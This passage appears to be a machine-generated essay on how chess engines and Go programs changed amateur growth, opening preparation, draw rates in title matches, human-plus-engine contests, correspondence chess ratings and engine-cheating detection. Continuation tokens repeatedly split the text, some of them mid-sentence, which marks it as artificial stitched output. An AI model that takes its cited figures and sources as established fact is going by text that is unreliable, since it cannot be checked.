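The pattern of growth is mild evidence against engines having played a large role. If they had drawn people in by making study easier, slow chess should have grown most, because study helps most there. But the amount of slow chess has hardly changed since 2012, although English players have had strong engines at home throughout. Rapid and online games grew instead, which fits better with phones, short breaks and lockdowns as causes.

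India's growth is harder to explain. Chess.com dates the boom there to Gukesh's title, but according to Doggers the number of rated games played in India had already more than doubled between 2010 and 2013, from 86,652 to 182,640. By then Anand, the country's first grandmaster, had made chess a national interest, and cheap computers had given Indian children the kind of training partner that Kasparov described. A generation of young grandmasters followed. Anand's example, computers and the growth in tournaments all influenced the same children, so the figures can't be used to separate their effects.

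The effect of AI on the number of Go players is hard to isolate, even though AlphaGo overtook professionals in a matter of months, while chess players had nearly twenty years to get used to stronger machines. In Japan and South Korea, Go had been losing players for decades before 2016, as its enthusiasts aged and children turned to video games. A further fall after AlphaGo would not by itself show that AI drove people away, unless the decline had clearly become steeper. Japan's best-known revival came around 2000 from a comic, Hikaru no Go, which sent children to Go classes much as The Queen's Gambit later sent adults to chess sites. In China, Go classes for children were a growing business both before and after AlphaGo. All three countries got the same programs at about the same time, so the programs can hardly have been the main cause where player numbers moved in different directions.

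## How engines changed preparation, learning and top-level play

Lee Sedol's complaint was about what is left for the best players to discover, so the growth in amateur play does not resolve it. In chess, engines have changed the opening most, because players can prepare the first fifteen or twenty moves at home.

### Preparing an opening with an engine

A grandmaster preparing for a particular opponent starts with a database of that person's games, which shows the openings they usually play. The grandmaster picks a line and analyses it with Stockfish or Leela, often on rented computers much faster than a laptop. The engine evaluates the possible moves at each turn, and the player saves the useful ones, with the best replies, in a branching file that can hold thousands of positions, then memorises it. The main aim is to find a novelty, a move nobody has yet played in that position in serious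 competition. The novelty need not be the engine's first choice, because a move that keeps the game level but leaves the opponent only one safe reply at each of the next few turns can be more useful than a slightly stronger move that the opponent has also studied.

Players who prepare with the same engine tend to reach the same conclusion, usually that Black can equalise. White has a small advantage from moving first, but in most major openings Black can use an engine to find a sequence of moves that brings the evaluation to about 0.0. Black needs to remember one such sequence for each of White's serious tries, and White has to find a problem that Black has not studied. If both players remember their preparation, they can reach a level position with few pieces left while hardly thinking for themselves. When players may consult engines during the game, as in correspondence chess, almost every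 top-level game is a draw.

Grandmasters prepared openings long before engines, but their notes contained mistakes that an opponent could find at the board. Engines removed most of these mistakes. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026), players still sometimes doubted an engine's judgement of closed or strategic positions until Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. After that, they could treat its recommendations as best, and their work shifted from questioning those recommendations to understanding them.

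Players respond by leaving the opponent's prepared analysis as early as they can, even if this means playing a slightly weaker move. One example comes from the current title match in Geneva between the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, and the Uzbek challenger, Javokhir Sindarov. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026), Gukesh played a novelty at move 8 of the tenth game, on 6 December, which avoided much known analysis. A move later Sindarov played an odd rook move that Gukesh had evidently not expected, and Gukesh thought for more than twenty minutes. Both players then had to work without preparation. At move 17 Gukesh offered a rook for a minor piece to open an attack, an idea that Sindarov said he had misjudged. Gukesh missed his best chance at move 25, Sindarov then got a slightly better position but failed to use it, and the game was drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of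 checks.

A draw between two heavily prepared players may have little to do with memorised moves that lead to an equal position. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) describes the previous game, also a draw, as the most error-ridden and enthralling of the match.

### Draws in title matches

The best-known evidence that engines are killing classical chess is the 2018 title match, in which Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve classical games. Carlsen kept his title by winning the rapid tiebreak 3–0. The table puts that match in context. It counts only classical games actually played, and it leaves out the separate championships that FIDE ran while the title was split from 1993 to 2006 and the 2007 championship, which was a tournament.

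| Title matches | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–85, Karpov–Kasparov (abandoned) | 48 | 40 | 83% |
| 1985–1990, four matches | 96 | 64 | 67% |
| 1993–2000, three matches | 53 | 39 | 74% |
| 2004–2010, four matches | 48 | 30 | 63% |
| 2012–2018, five matches | 57 | 46 | 81% |
| 2021–2024, three matches | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| 2026, after ten games of fourteen | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Draws were common in world championship matches before engines were strong enough to help a world champion. Karpov and Kasparov drew 40 of their 48 games in 1984–85, when a player needed six wins to take the match and neither would take risks. The draw rate was high again from 2012 to 2018, which fits the idea that engines had made openings safer. But it then fell, although engines were much stronger by 2021 and players trusted them more. Ding Liren and Ian Nepomniachtchi drew only eight of fourteen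 games in 2023, and Gukesh and Ding drew nine of fourteen in 2024.

After four draws in the 2026 World Championship, Sindarov won the fifth game when Gukesh offered a queen exchange that led to a lost endgame, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026). He also won the sixth, with what IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026) calls an exchange sacrifice in the opening. The next four games were draws, leaving him ahead 6–4.

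These figures depend heavily on a few people. Carlsen played in every match from 2013 to 2021, and 43 of the 56 games in those matches were draws (77%), compared with 17 of the 28 games in the two matches after he left (61%). Chance also matters in matches this short. If each game has a 75% chance of ending in a draw, twelve draws in a row will happen in about one match in thirty.

The 2018 games were also more eventful than the score suggests. Carlsen had winning chances in the first, which lasted 115 moves. In the sixth, an engine found a long forced win for Caruana that a person could not reasonably be expected to see. In the twelfth, Carlsen had the better position and more time, but he offered a draw because he expected to win the tiebreak. That draw resulted from the match format rather than engine preparation.

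### Did engines raise the draw rate, or did players get stronger?

Stronger players draw more often. Before the pandemic, two players rated 1700 drew about 27% of their games and two rated 2300 about 40%, according to Ben-Moshe and Genesove. A rise in draws might therefore mean only that everyone had improved. Ratings can't show whether this happened, because they stay the same if all players improve equally. FIDE has also changed the scale. It gave almost all women 100 points in 1987 and in 2024 gave points to many players rated under 2000, according to ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*.

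Ben-Moshe and Genesove got around this by looking at draws. They collected 3.9 million in-person classical games from March 2015 to November 2023, leaving out team and league games, and compared the five years before the pandemic with the period from September 2021. The draw rate, which had been almost flat before the pandemic, rose from 23.6% to 27.7% and stayed high. Changes in the players' ratings explained only about 0.2 percentage points of the rise. Among pairs of players who met in both periods with the same colours, the draw rate still rose by about four points with ratings held constant.

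They then estimated which pre-pandemic ratings would have produced the later results. In their best fit, two players rated 2000 now draw about as often as two players rated 2144 did before the pandemic, and two players rated 1700 as often as two rated 1906. They fitted this conversion to draws alone, but it also accounted for more than 90% of the change in how often White and Black won. We would expect this if most players had become stronger without a matching rise in their ratings.

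Engines may have raised the draw rate by making players stronger, so the two explanations are compatible. The evidence that engines were the cause is mainly timing, since Stockfish switched to a neural network in 2020, between the two periods. But the pandemic came at the same time and gave people months at home to study and play online, with or without an engine. Children who improved during that time returned with ratings that were too low, and a game between two of them would look unusually strong for their ratings. That effect should have faded as their ratings caught up, but the draw rate at given ratings kept rising by about 0.7 points a year until late 2023. The data did not include the moves of the games or who used engines, so they cannot show whether the extra draws came from memorised openings or from better defence later in the game.

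Their estimates also mostly cover players with average ratings between 1700 and 2300, far below the elite. The increase in draws was largest around 2100 and somewhat smaller at 2300. If engines mainly raised draws by letting both sides memorise lines that lead to equal positions, we might expect the biggest increase among the professionals who memorise most. The title matches show no such rise after 2020, but there are far too few of them to rule one out.

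*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared 11.6 million moves by leading players and their opponents with the choices of Stockfish 16. The leading players were the top 20 overall, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65 in each year from 1985 to 2021. The study left out the first ten moves of each game, which are usually well-known theory, and everything after move 60. Its main measure was accuracy, which weighs a mistake by how much it reduces the player's chance of winning, so a careless move in an already won game counts for little.

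The top players improved fairly steadily over nearly four decades, with no sudden jump when engines became stronger than people or when neural networks arrived. The juniors did improve sharply in the late 1990s. Among the top players, the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice closely tracked the strength of the best engine on sale (a correlation of 0.75), but almost any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. Both groups played slightly worse in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted tournaments.

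The steady improvement began well before engines could teach a world-class player anything, which supports the view that elite players were getting stronger anyway. But the study by Bilalić and colleagues can't separate understanding from memory. Elite preparation often runs well past move 10, so some of the accurate moves they counted were probably memorized. Players who train with Stockfish will also score well when Stockfish is used to measure accuracy.

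### Faster games, new scoring and Carlsen's withdrawal

Organisers were already trying to stop players agreeing quick draws before anyone blamed engines for them. Some tournaments banned draw offers, and recent title matches have allowed them only after a set number of moves, 30 in 2018 and 40 in 2021. Such rules prevent early draws by agreement, but players can still draw by repeating moves or exchanging all the pieces.

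Some tournaments give players more reason to take risks by awarding three points for a win and one for a draw, instead of the traditional one point and half a point. Suppose a safe move always leads to a draw, while a risky move wins with probability p, loses with probability q and otherwise draws. Under traditional scoring, the risky move earns more points on average only if p is greater than q. Under three-point scoring, it does so whenever 3p + (1 − p − q) is greater than 1, which simplifies to 2p greater than q. A player with a 10% chance of winning can then accept almost a 20% chance of losing.

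Norway Chess, an elite tournament, gives three points for a classical win. After a draw, the players meet again in an "armageddon" game, in which White has more time but Black wins the contest if the game is drawn. The winner gets one and a half points and the loser one. If both players are equally likely to win the armageddon game, a draw is worth 1.25 points on average. A risky move with probability p of winning and q of losing is then worth playing over a certain draw if 1.4p is greater than q. This is a weaker incentive to take risks than giving three points for a win and one for a draw, though every contest has a winner. FIDE still counts a draw as half a point for ratings under either system, and invitations depend partly on ratings, so professionals have a reason to stay cautious.

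A prepared novelty is at least as dangerous in a fast game as in a slow one, because the opponent has less time to work out a reply. But players make more mistakes once they are out of their preparation, and more games have a winner. Norway Chess has created the Total Chess World Championship Tour, which combines fast classical, rapid and blitz games. The announced fast classical format is 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, which gives each player 75 minutes over 60 moves. FIDE normally requires 120 minutes for rated classical games between top players. Carlsen and Caruana were in the field for a FIDE-approved pilot in Budapest in November 2026, and the full tour is due to start in 2027, according to ChessBase's *Chess stars set for Total Chess World Championship Tour pilot in Budapest* (2026).

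The pilot ended awkwardly, with Carlsen forfeiting several games, including three against the Russian grandmaster Vladislav Artemiev while their match was still undecided. FIDE referred the forfeits to its ethics commission and criticised the officials, according to ChessBase's *FIDE statement on the conclusion of the Total Chess World Championship Tour* (2026).

People who say engines drove elite players away from classical chess mainly cite Carlsen. In July 2022, after winning five title matches, he announced on his podcast that he would not defend the title. He said he wasn't motivated to play another match, had little to gain and didn't particularly enjoy such matches. He has also argued that title matches have too few games, which makes players cautious, and that more games at a faster pace would be better. Engines are part of the explanation, because preparing for a title match takes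 months of opening work, most of it with an engine. But after five wins, almost anyone would be less motivated to play a sixth match.

Carlsen's case also differs from Lee's because Lee stopped playing Go professionally, while Carlsen gave up one event and kept competing, including in classical tournaments. His complaint is closer to a dislike of homework, which a change in format can reduce. He has not said that a stronger machine made winning worthless.

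### Chess960

The most direct way to make opening files useless is to change the starting position. In Chess960, which the former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996, a random draw determines the order of the pieces behind the pawns. The bishops must stand on opposite colours and the king between the rooks, and Black's pieces mirror White's. These rules allow 960 starting positions, and players learn which one they will play only shortly before the game. They cannot prepare all 960 to the usual depth, although practice with an engine still improves their general judgement.

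Chess960 was a niche variant until February 2024, when the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner organised an elite event with Carlsen at Weissenhaus, a resort on the Baltic coast. A tour called Freestyle Chess followed in 2025. (In the 2000s, "freestyle" meant almost the opposite, contests in which players could use engines.) Early in 2025, FIDE and the organisers argued over who could award a world championship title.

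They now work together, and ChessBase's *Road to Weissenhaus 2027* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they jointly confirmed the last qualifying places for the 2027 FIDE Freestyle Chess World Championship. The open and women's events, both due in February, will each have eight players, and five had already qualified for each. Much of the qualifying happens online. ChessBase's *Pranav Venkatesh and Anna Muzychuk qualify* (2026) reports that Pranav, an Indian grandmaster, earned his place by leading the standings after 19 weeks of online play. Chess960 therefore has an official title and regular events, but it remains an addition to classical chess, which still decides the main championship. Online qualifiers also replace the problem of preparation with the harder one of making sure that no player is using an engine.

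### Learning from chess computers

For ordinary players, the more important question is whether engines help them learn. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) tested this by comparing Western European and Soviet players. Shops in Western Europe began selling chess computers in 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get them until 1989 because of a Western trade embargo and the lack of a Soviet product. If the machines helped, Western players should have pulled ahead after 1977 and lost that advantage once both groups could buy them.

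The study followed 19,285 tournament players from 1970 to 2000, comparing each player with their own earlier results and allowing for age and for changes that affected everyone in a given year. Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points on average, a small gain worth about 1.6 extra points per 100 games against an equal opponent. In games between players from the two regions, access raised the chance of winning by about six percentage points.

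The details make a coincidence less likely. Early machines always opened the same way when they played White, so people mostly practised with the white pieces. Western players' moves improved more clearly in their games as White, although the difference between the colours was not statistically significant. The gains were concentrated among players weaker than the best machine on sale that year. Players also gained more in countries with few chess events per player, which suggests the computers were replacing human training partners.

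Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players with access to chess computers benefited slightly less from their opponents' blunders. An opponent's blunder, defined as a move among the worst tenth by centipawn loss, raised the chance of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access and by about 30 for players with it. They think that people who practise against a machine see fewer human mistakes and learn less about punishing them. Players with access still won more often overall, so this is a small side effect and not a general loss of skill.

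The study can't show how much an individual gains from using a chess computer, because its data cover only where players lived, not who owned one. The 11-point estimate includes the many players who never used one, so it probably understates the gain for those who did. Other differences between East and West could also have played a part, especially after 1989, when Soviet players could suddenly travel and emigrate. The machines of the 1980s are also not a good guide to current engines, which people mostly use to check their games and prepare openings.

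### What happened to professional Go

Go gives a cleaner test because the change there was sudden. But Go games almost never end in a draw, so researchers have to detect improvement by judging the quality of the moves instead of using the draw rate.

The best-known study is by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, published in PNAS in 2023. They used a Go engine to evaluate more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, simulating billions of alternative continuations to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances. Professionals made clearly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more novel moves, those that departed from all earlier games in the database, and these moves became more strongly associated with good decisions.

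Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, dated the effect more precisely by studying 749,190 professional moves around the public release of a strong Go program in early 2017. Move quality improved most early in the game, when uncertainty is greatest. Bilalić and colleagues put the effect at more than half a percentage point within a year and two points in less than two years, after which it levelled off. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

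Neither before-and-after comparison can fully rule out the effects of other changes in the same years. An earlier study by Shin and colleagues, which Bilalić and colleagues also describe, provides better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Players in the South Korean army did not have access to the new programs, and unlike their civilian colleagues they did not improve significantly. Military service itself could have held them back, but this study compares the two groups over the same period.

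All of this supports Lee's remark that professionals improved quickly by learning from AI, but it doesn't settle whether they became more creative. Memorising engine moves would produce the same early-game gains, and a move counts as novel if nobody had played it before, even if the player copied it from a program. The PNAS result is good evidence that Go became more varied for spectators, but weaker evidence that people discovered the new ideas themselves, which is what Lee felt had been lost.

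### Younger grandmasters and players far from the centres

Chess players have also become strong at younger ages. Fischer became a grandmaster in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, a record that stood until Judit Polgár of Hungary beat it by two months in 1991. By 2002 the record had fallen by almost three more years, to 12 years and 7 months. It took until 2021 for Abhimanyu Mishra, an American, to lower it by another three months, to 12 years and 4 months.

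The same decade stands out in a study by Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, which compared the moves of world champions and their opponents with an engine's choices. ChessBase's *Chess and scientific research* describes the sample of 24,000 games, played between 1890 and 2014. Later generations played better and reached their peak faster, and the improvement was steepest in the 1990s, when engines were spreading on home computers, according to Cosmos. The juniors in the study by Bilalić and colleagues also improved sharply in those years.

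Three kinds of evidence point to the 1990s, but home engines, game databases and the internet arrived together, and there were also more tournaments in which a child could earn the title. The slow progress since 2002 suggests that making already superhuman engines stronger did little to speed up learning. Another possible explanation is that a child needs a certain number of years to become a grandmaster.

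Bilalić and colleagues give Carlsen as an example of a player whom the new tools freed from geography, since Norway had little chess history, but he is only one player, and he had a Norwegian grandmaster, Simen Agdestein, as a trainer. The finding that chess computers helped more where chess events were scarce is better evidence because it covers thousands of players. However, it measures scarcity only by country, so a player in a remote village counts the same as one in the capital.

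### What would show whether engines enriched or impoverished elite chess

Draw rates and accuracy can't answer this question, because a draw can be a memorised sequence or five hours of mistakes and escapes, and accurate play can come from understanding or from memorised preparation. Clock times, which electronic boards now record in most elite events, would be better evidence. Players usually make prepared moves within seconds and slow down when their preparation ends. Researchers could find that point in every top-level game since these records began and see whether it has moved later. If players now start thinking at move 20 instead of move 12, preparation with engines has replaced some of their thinking at the board. If the point has stayed the same or moved earlier, because players avoid known lines as Sindarov did with his rook move, Kasparov's view that engines encourage new ideas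 would be more plausible.

Engines could narrow the range of openings by steering everyone to the same few safe defences, or widen it by showing that unfashionable openings are playable. Carlsen said in June 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style", which suggests that engines enriched play, unless everyone changed in the same direction. Measuring how evenly elite games are spread over different openings each year would show which effect was larger. Shin's measure of novelty would also be more useful if it separated new moves that were an engine's first choice from those that were not.

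Comparing Chess960 with standard chess is the most direct way to estimate how much of standard chess is preparation. If the same elite players played both at the same classical pace, the difference in their rates of draws and mistakes would be a rough measure, although some of it would come from the unfamiliar positions. The pace would have to match because faster games have fewer draws whatever the starting position. Carlsen, Caruana and others already play both forms, but most of their Chess960 games have been faster than traditional classical chess.

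## Contests in which engines are allowed

Chess players have been testing the open-tools view for nearly thirty years in contests where people play with the help of engines. If these contests still measure human skill, the same people should keep winning them, and people with engines should do better than engines alone.

### From León to the freestyle tournaments

In June 1998 Kasparov played six games in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, and each player had a computer beside the board. Kasparov had proposed the format, which he called advanced chess. He expected players who no longer had to worry about blunders to put more thought into strategy. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but the match with computers ended 3–3. In his 2010 essay he explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Ten games are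 a small sample, but engine help seemed to narrow the gap between the two players.

The best-known event was the 2005 PAL/CSS freestyle tournament on the Playchess site, which let people enter with any help they liked, including engines, databases and other players. According to Kasparov, teams of people and machines did better than the strongest machines alone, and a strong player with a laptop could beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated around 1700 and 1400, won the tournament using three ordinary computers at once.

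Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the computers to look very deeply into positions (*Deep Thinking*, quoted in Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*). Coaching matters because an engine searches most lines only shallowly. A person who suspects that a line is better than it seems can enter its first few moves by hand, let the engine search from there and bring the result back to the current position. With several computers, the person can also compare engines and look harder where their results differ.

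He drew the general conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone, and also better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process. People now often quote this in discussions of AI at work, but one tournament is thin support for it. Nobody measured the quality of anyone's process, so the main evidence that the amateurs had a better one is that they won. They may also have been lucky, since such an event comes down to a few games.

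### What the Krakowski study found

Krakowski and colleagues had much more data, covering 112 players in 3,281 tournaments. They collected the official human-plus-engine and engine-only tournaments held up to 2017, picked out the entrants who were FIDE members, and added those people's ordinary tournament games from 2000 onwards. In the engine-only events, people selected and tuned the programs that chose the moves.

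Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of human-plus-engine games and 77% of engine-only games. Games also got longer across the three types, from about 40 moves to 50 and then 70. Players in human-plus-engine games made bad mistakes at about a sixth of the rate in ordinary games.

In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win a game. In human-plus-engine games, a higher player rating made no detectable difference to the chance of winning and only slightly reduced the chance of losing. The engine's rating had no detectable effect either, probably because nearly everyone could get a good engine. But players whose record in earlier human-plus-engine events was one standard deviation better were about 8 percentage points more likely to win.

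This supports one part of Kasparov's claim, that chess strength matters little once everyone has an engine. It also suggests that the winners had some lasting advantage. Krakowski and colleagues traced the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their sample and found that ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six of the 12 had an official chess rating, and their average rating was 1994.

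The study is less clear about what the advantage was. It accounts for the engine's rating but not the computer it ran on, so some players may have kept winning because they consistently had faster machines. Krakowski and colleagues also tried to explain how people add value in engine-only tournaments but could not, perhaps because the winners kept their settings secret.

The study also reports that engine skill may be negatively related to ordinary chess skill, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from only 84 engine-only games, and the result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The calculation also follows the same players over time, so it tests whether their engine results got worse as their ratings rose. It provides little evidence about whether strong players are worse with engines than weak ones.

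### When people stopped adding strength

Strong players gradually left human-plus-engine events. The average rating of the FIDE members taking part fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014, according to Krakowski and colleagues. They think strong players lost interest as their chess skill lost its value there. The PAL/CSS series ended in 2008, and later events on the Infinity Chess site drew less attention.

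*AI in Chess* (2026), an online overview, dates the end of the human-plus-engine era to about 2014, but results from that year are mixed. Kevin Kelly reported in Wired that in the Freestyle Battle, an Infinity Chess event open to engines playing alone and to human-plus-engine teams, engines won 42 games and teams won 53. These totals depend on how many entrants of each kind took part and what hardware they had, so they show only that the teams were still competitive. In August 2014 Nakamura, assisted by Rybka, a top engine from 2008, drew one game against Stockfish and lost another. This suggests that even a world-class player could not make up for an engine six years out of date, although two games are a very small sample.

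A proper test of whether a person can improve on an engine's play would match a person using an engine against the same engine alone, on the same hardware, over hundreds of games. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from correspondence chess, where for decades players have had strong engines and plenty of time to use them.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023), an American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes games in which his own ideas still beat opponents with engines. He says he once reached a position analysed in a 2014 opening book, where engines recommended castling because it kept White a pawn ahead. But the endgame that followed was a draw, since Black could block the extra pawn. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different endgame, which was winning but too far ahead for the engines of the time to find.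 In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that he had thought of himself and then confirmed with a computer. Both people and engines had missed the move because it seemed at first to lose a piece.

Engines with neural networks ended this, he says. In one game of the final he won, which began in 2020, he slowly moved his pieces around behind a fixed line of pawns, trying to lure an opponent's pawn forward three squares. The first step took 37 moves. He judged that the next would take more than fifty, and the rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, so he changed plans and drew after 119 moves. He won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In the 1960s Hans Berliner had won the same title with twelve more wins than losses.

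In slow play, people could still add something to an engine's play until about 2017, but by the early 2020s their help rarely produced a win. Draws make it harder to tell when people stopped adding anything. If the opponent's engine already defends well enough to draw, a person may make their own engine slightly stronger and still not win. The disappearance of wins shows that human help no longer decides games, but it may still improve the moves.

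### A world final without a normal win

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the main correspondence events, now mostly on its own server. In the 33rd world championship final, held from November 2022 to August 2025, 17 players each faced every other player once. Of the 136 games, 126 were drawn. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), the other ten had a winner only because former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. His opponents in those games became joint world champions.

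The other six players had drawn with Dronov, so they finished with 8 points, half a point behind the champions. In effect, the title went to the players whose games against him were still unfinished. The ICCF's tie-breaks could not separate the ten. The first counts wins, and each had one. The second, Sonneborn-Berger, adds the final scores of the opponents a player has beaten to half the scores of those the player has drawn with. All ten had beaten Dronov and drawn with everyone else, so their totals were identical. The third compares the tied players' games against each other, which were all draws.

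The ICCF later changed its rule on deaths. Since January 2026, adjudicators have ruled on a dead player's unfinished games in individual events if the player had made at least one move and had not already lost a game on time in that event.

The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the organisers could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. Tani (2026) notes with regret in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of its games had finished by August 2026, all in draws. The organisers now plan to start the 35th final in 2027 instead of late 2026.

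### Rating players who almost always draw

Elo ratings work badly in these conditions. A draw between two equally rated players changes neither rating, so the leading players' ratings barely moved. In 2021 the ICCF asked Mark Glickman, a Harvard statistician who had already designed widely used rating systems, for a replacement. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) describes the new system, which he based on 392,658 games by 8,976 players from January 2016 to March 2022. About 95% of the games between top-rated players in this data were draws.

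His model gives every player a strength θ, which is 0 at a rating of 1500 and rises by 1 for about every 174 points. In the version that the ICCF adopted, which ignores the advantage of playing White, the chance of a draw between two players of equal strength is

P(draw) = e^(β₀ + β₁θ) / (2 + e^(β₀ + β₁θ))

Here β₀ sets how common draws are at a rating of 1500, and β₁ sets how much more common they become as ratings rise. With the values that best predicted later games, the chance of a draw was 42% between two players rated 1500 and 95% between two rated 2500.

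The ICCF did not use those values. Under them, a draw between leading players still hardly changed their ratings, and many players then rated 2400 or more would have passed 3000, which officials thought members would not accept. The adopted values give draw chances of 60% and 80%. The official ratings therefore treat a draw between two top players as more informative than it is according to the data.

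Titles may have a similar problem. To make progress towards one, a player must score at least what someone with the minimum rating for the title would be expected to score against the same opponents. If that expected score is half the points or less, drawing every game is enough. In the 14 months to May 2026, when the leading players could hardly beat each other, the ICCF awarded 841 titles, or about 60 a month, according to *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026* (Frerichs, 2026). In the previous 12 months it awarded 462, or about 39 a month.

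### Attempts to bring back winners

The ICCF cannot realistically ban engines, because players analyse at home for months. Its rules now explicitly require every rated event to allow computers. It still has to check who is playing, because a contest that allows every tool can be unfair if one entrant can play as several. The ICCF (2026) rules forbid anyone to hold multiple accounts under different names, whether a person or a program runs them.

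The most original change so far is a tie-break that rewards players for predicting their opponents' moves. Correspondence players can already send conditional moves, which are replies that take effect only if the opponent makes a particular move. Under ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024), each player must send at least one conditional move every turn between two chosen moves of the game, usually the 11th and the 40th, and gets a point whenever the opponent plays the predicted move. If the game is a draw, the player with more points wins the prediction contest, and Black wins it if the points are equal. These wins break ties between players with the same tournament score. Organisers have been able to choose this tie-break since the 2024 congress approved it, and events that use it drop the usual requirement that players win more games than they lose to take a prize or title.

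Marjan Šemrl, who invented the prediction-point system, said correspondence play had come down to starting the engine, walking the dog for a few hours and copying the move to the server. With prediction points, he was again spending long hours on analysis and had his positions in his head. In the test tournament, every game finished by June 2024 was a draw, but the prediction points clearly separated the players.

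It is less clear what skill the points measure. Players who always play the engine's first choice are easy to predict, so they have a reason to choose other moves that are just as safe. The ICCF sees this as an advantage, because it should push players towards moves the computer did not suggest. But when several moves are equally good, predicting which one an opponent will play is partly guesswork. The ICCF accepts this for endgames, so it recommends stopping the count at move 40.

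Another experiment gives more points in a draw to the side with more material. The retired Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar proposed scoring a win 5–0, a draw with unequal material 3–1, and other draws 2–2. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) introduced a 13-player tournament that began in November 2025 to test this system as a tie-break. At the time, about 98% of games in many events were draws. One reader objected that the side with more material is not always the side with winning chances, and that players would stop sacrificing pieces. In reply to earlier comments, Rutar said White would have a reason to avoid dull openings, because an equal draw would count as a success for Black.

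Another test event makes players start from openings that already favour one side, as engine championships do. One entrant wrote that he was looking forward to a tournament where 99% of the games would not be draws, in a forum thread started by Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*. Such openings are probably the surest way to get wins, but the result may depend mainly on who got the favoured side, so each pair of opponents would need to play each opening from both sides.

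The ICCF has also created a Chess960 world championship, but shuffling the starting pieces helps less when engines are allowed than it does at the board, because an engine can analyse an unfamiliar starting position like any other. The ICCF's last Chess960 World Cup final had seven players and lasted from August 2022 to June 2026. The organisers still needed an extra tie-break, which favoured the player with the lower rating, according to *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026).

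### Who still enters

Correspondence chess is small but has not collapsed. Lockwood (2025), in *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress*, estimates its market at "no more than a few thousand worldwide". In 2025, 1,000 players from 59 countries entered tournaments where they could earn titles, compared with 1,086 in 2024 and 1,023 in 2023. There were 406 entries in the first half of 2026, a fifth fewer than in the same months of 2025. But entries to the opening round of the world championship rose from 180 to 221 in 2026, and entries to the semi-finals fell only from 135 to 130. Games by post have nearly vanished, with 33 new entrants in 2024 (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Postal Tournament Office*).

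The best correspondence players are mostly not the people who do well at ordinary chess. Of the 13 strong correspondence players in Nickel's test event, only one was also an over-the-board grandmaster. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) is short of money, and at its 2025 congress officials proposed abolishing prizes and raising entry fees by 50%.

### What these contests measure

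Below the top level, correspondence games still produce winners. Of the 17,414 games from January 2021 to March 2022 that Glickman used to check his model, 5,149 had a winner, or about 30%. Since everyone was allowed an engine, the losers must have used theirs less well, had weaker ones or relied more on their own judgement. Patience probably matters a lot, because a player who lets the engine run for a day and checks several alternatives will avoid mistakes that someone in a hurry makes. Computing power also helps, though less once both players have enough to hold a draw. Edwards says most players can now afford a powerful desktop computer.

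At the top level of correspondence chess, players no longer win games by choosing well among engine lines. They can still pick positions that suit long manoeuvres, as Edwards did, or predict what an opponent will choose, but the ICCF has had to devise new scoring methods for these skills to affect results.

This record gives limited support to AI-assisted categories in other contests. For at least a decade, people using engines competed on a real skill that was partly separate from playing chess, and the best at it were often not the best chess players. But few people watched, strong players left, and then the engines became so good that the human contribution hardly affected results. Other contests may not have the same problem with draws, since the organisers of a hacking contest, for example, can set harder puzzles each year. But those contests could still reach the point where the people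 on AI-assisted teams make no difference.

Organisers could find out when human teammates stop adding strength to an AI by entering the AI alone in the same event, with the same computing budget as the teams, and publishing its results. Chess organisers never did this consistently, so nobody can say exactly when it happened in chess.

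## How engine help is detected from the moves

Organisers enforcing the ban on engines can catch a player with a search only on the day of the game, but an analyst can check the moves months later, cheaply and without searching anyone. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, made this argument in his blog post *Littlewood's Law* (2013). In 2019 he competed with Chess.com, Lichess and ChessBase to provide cheating detection for FIDE, and his is now the only method FIDE has approved, according to Time.

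The simplest measure is the match rate, the share of a player's moves that are the engine's first choice. On its own it can badly mislead, because some moves are more or less forced. When an opponent captures a queen and the player can take back, a beginner and an engine will usually play the same move. People who accused Vladimir Kramnik of cheating in his 2006 title match against Veselin Topalov noted that more than 80% of his moves in the second game matched the engine Rybka. According to ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*, Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of those moves were more or less forced and that the match rate for the others was quite normal.

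### From engine evaluations to probabilities

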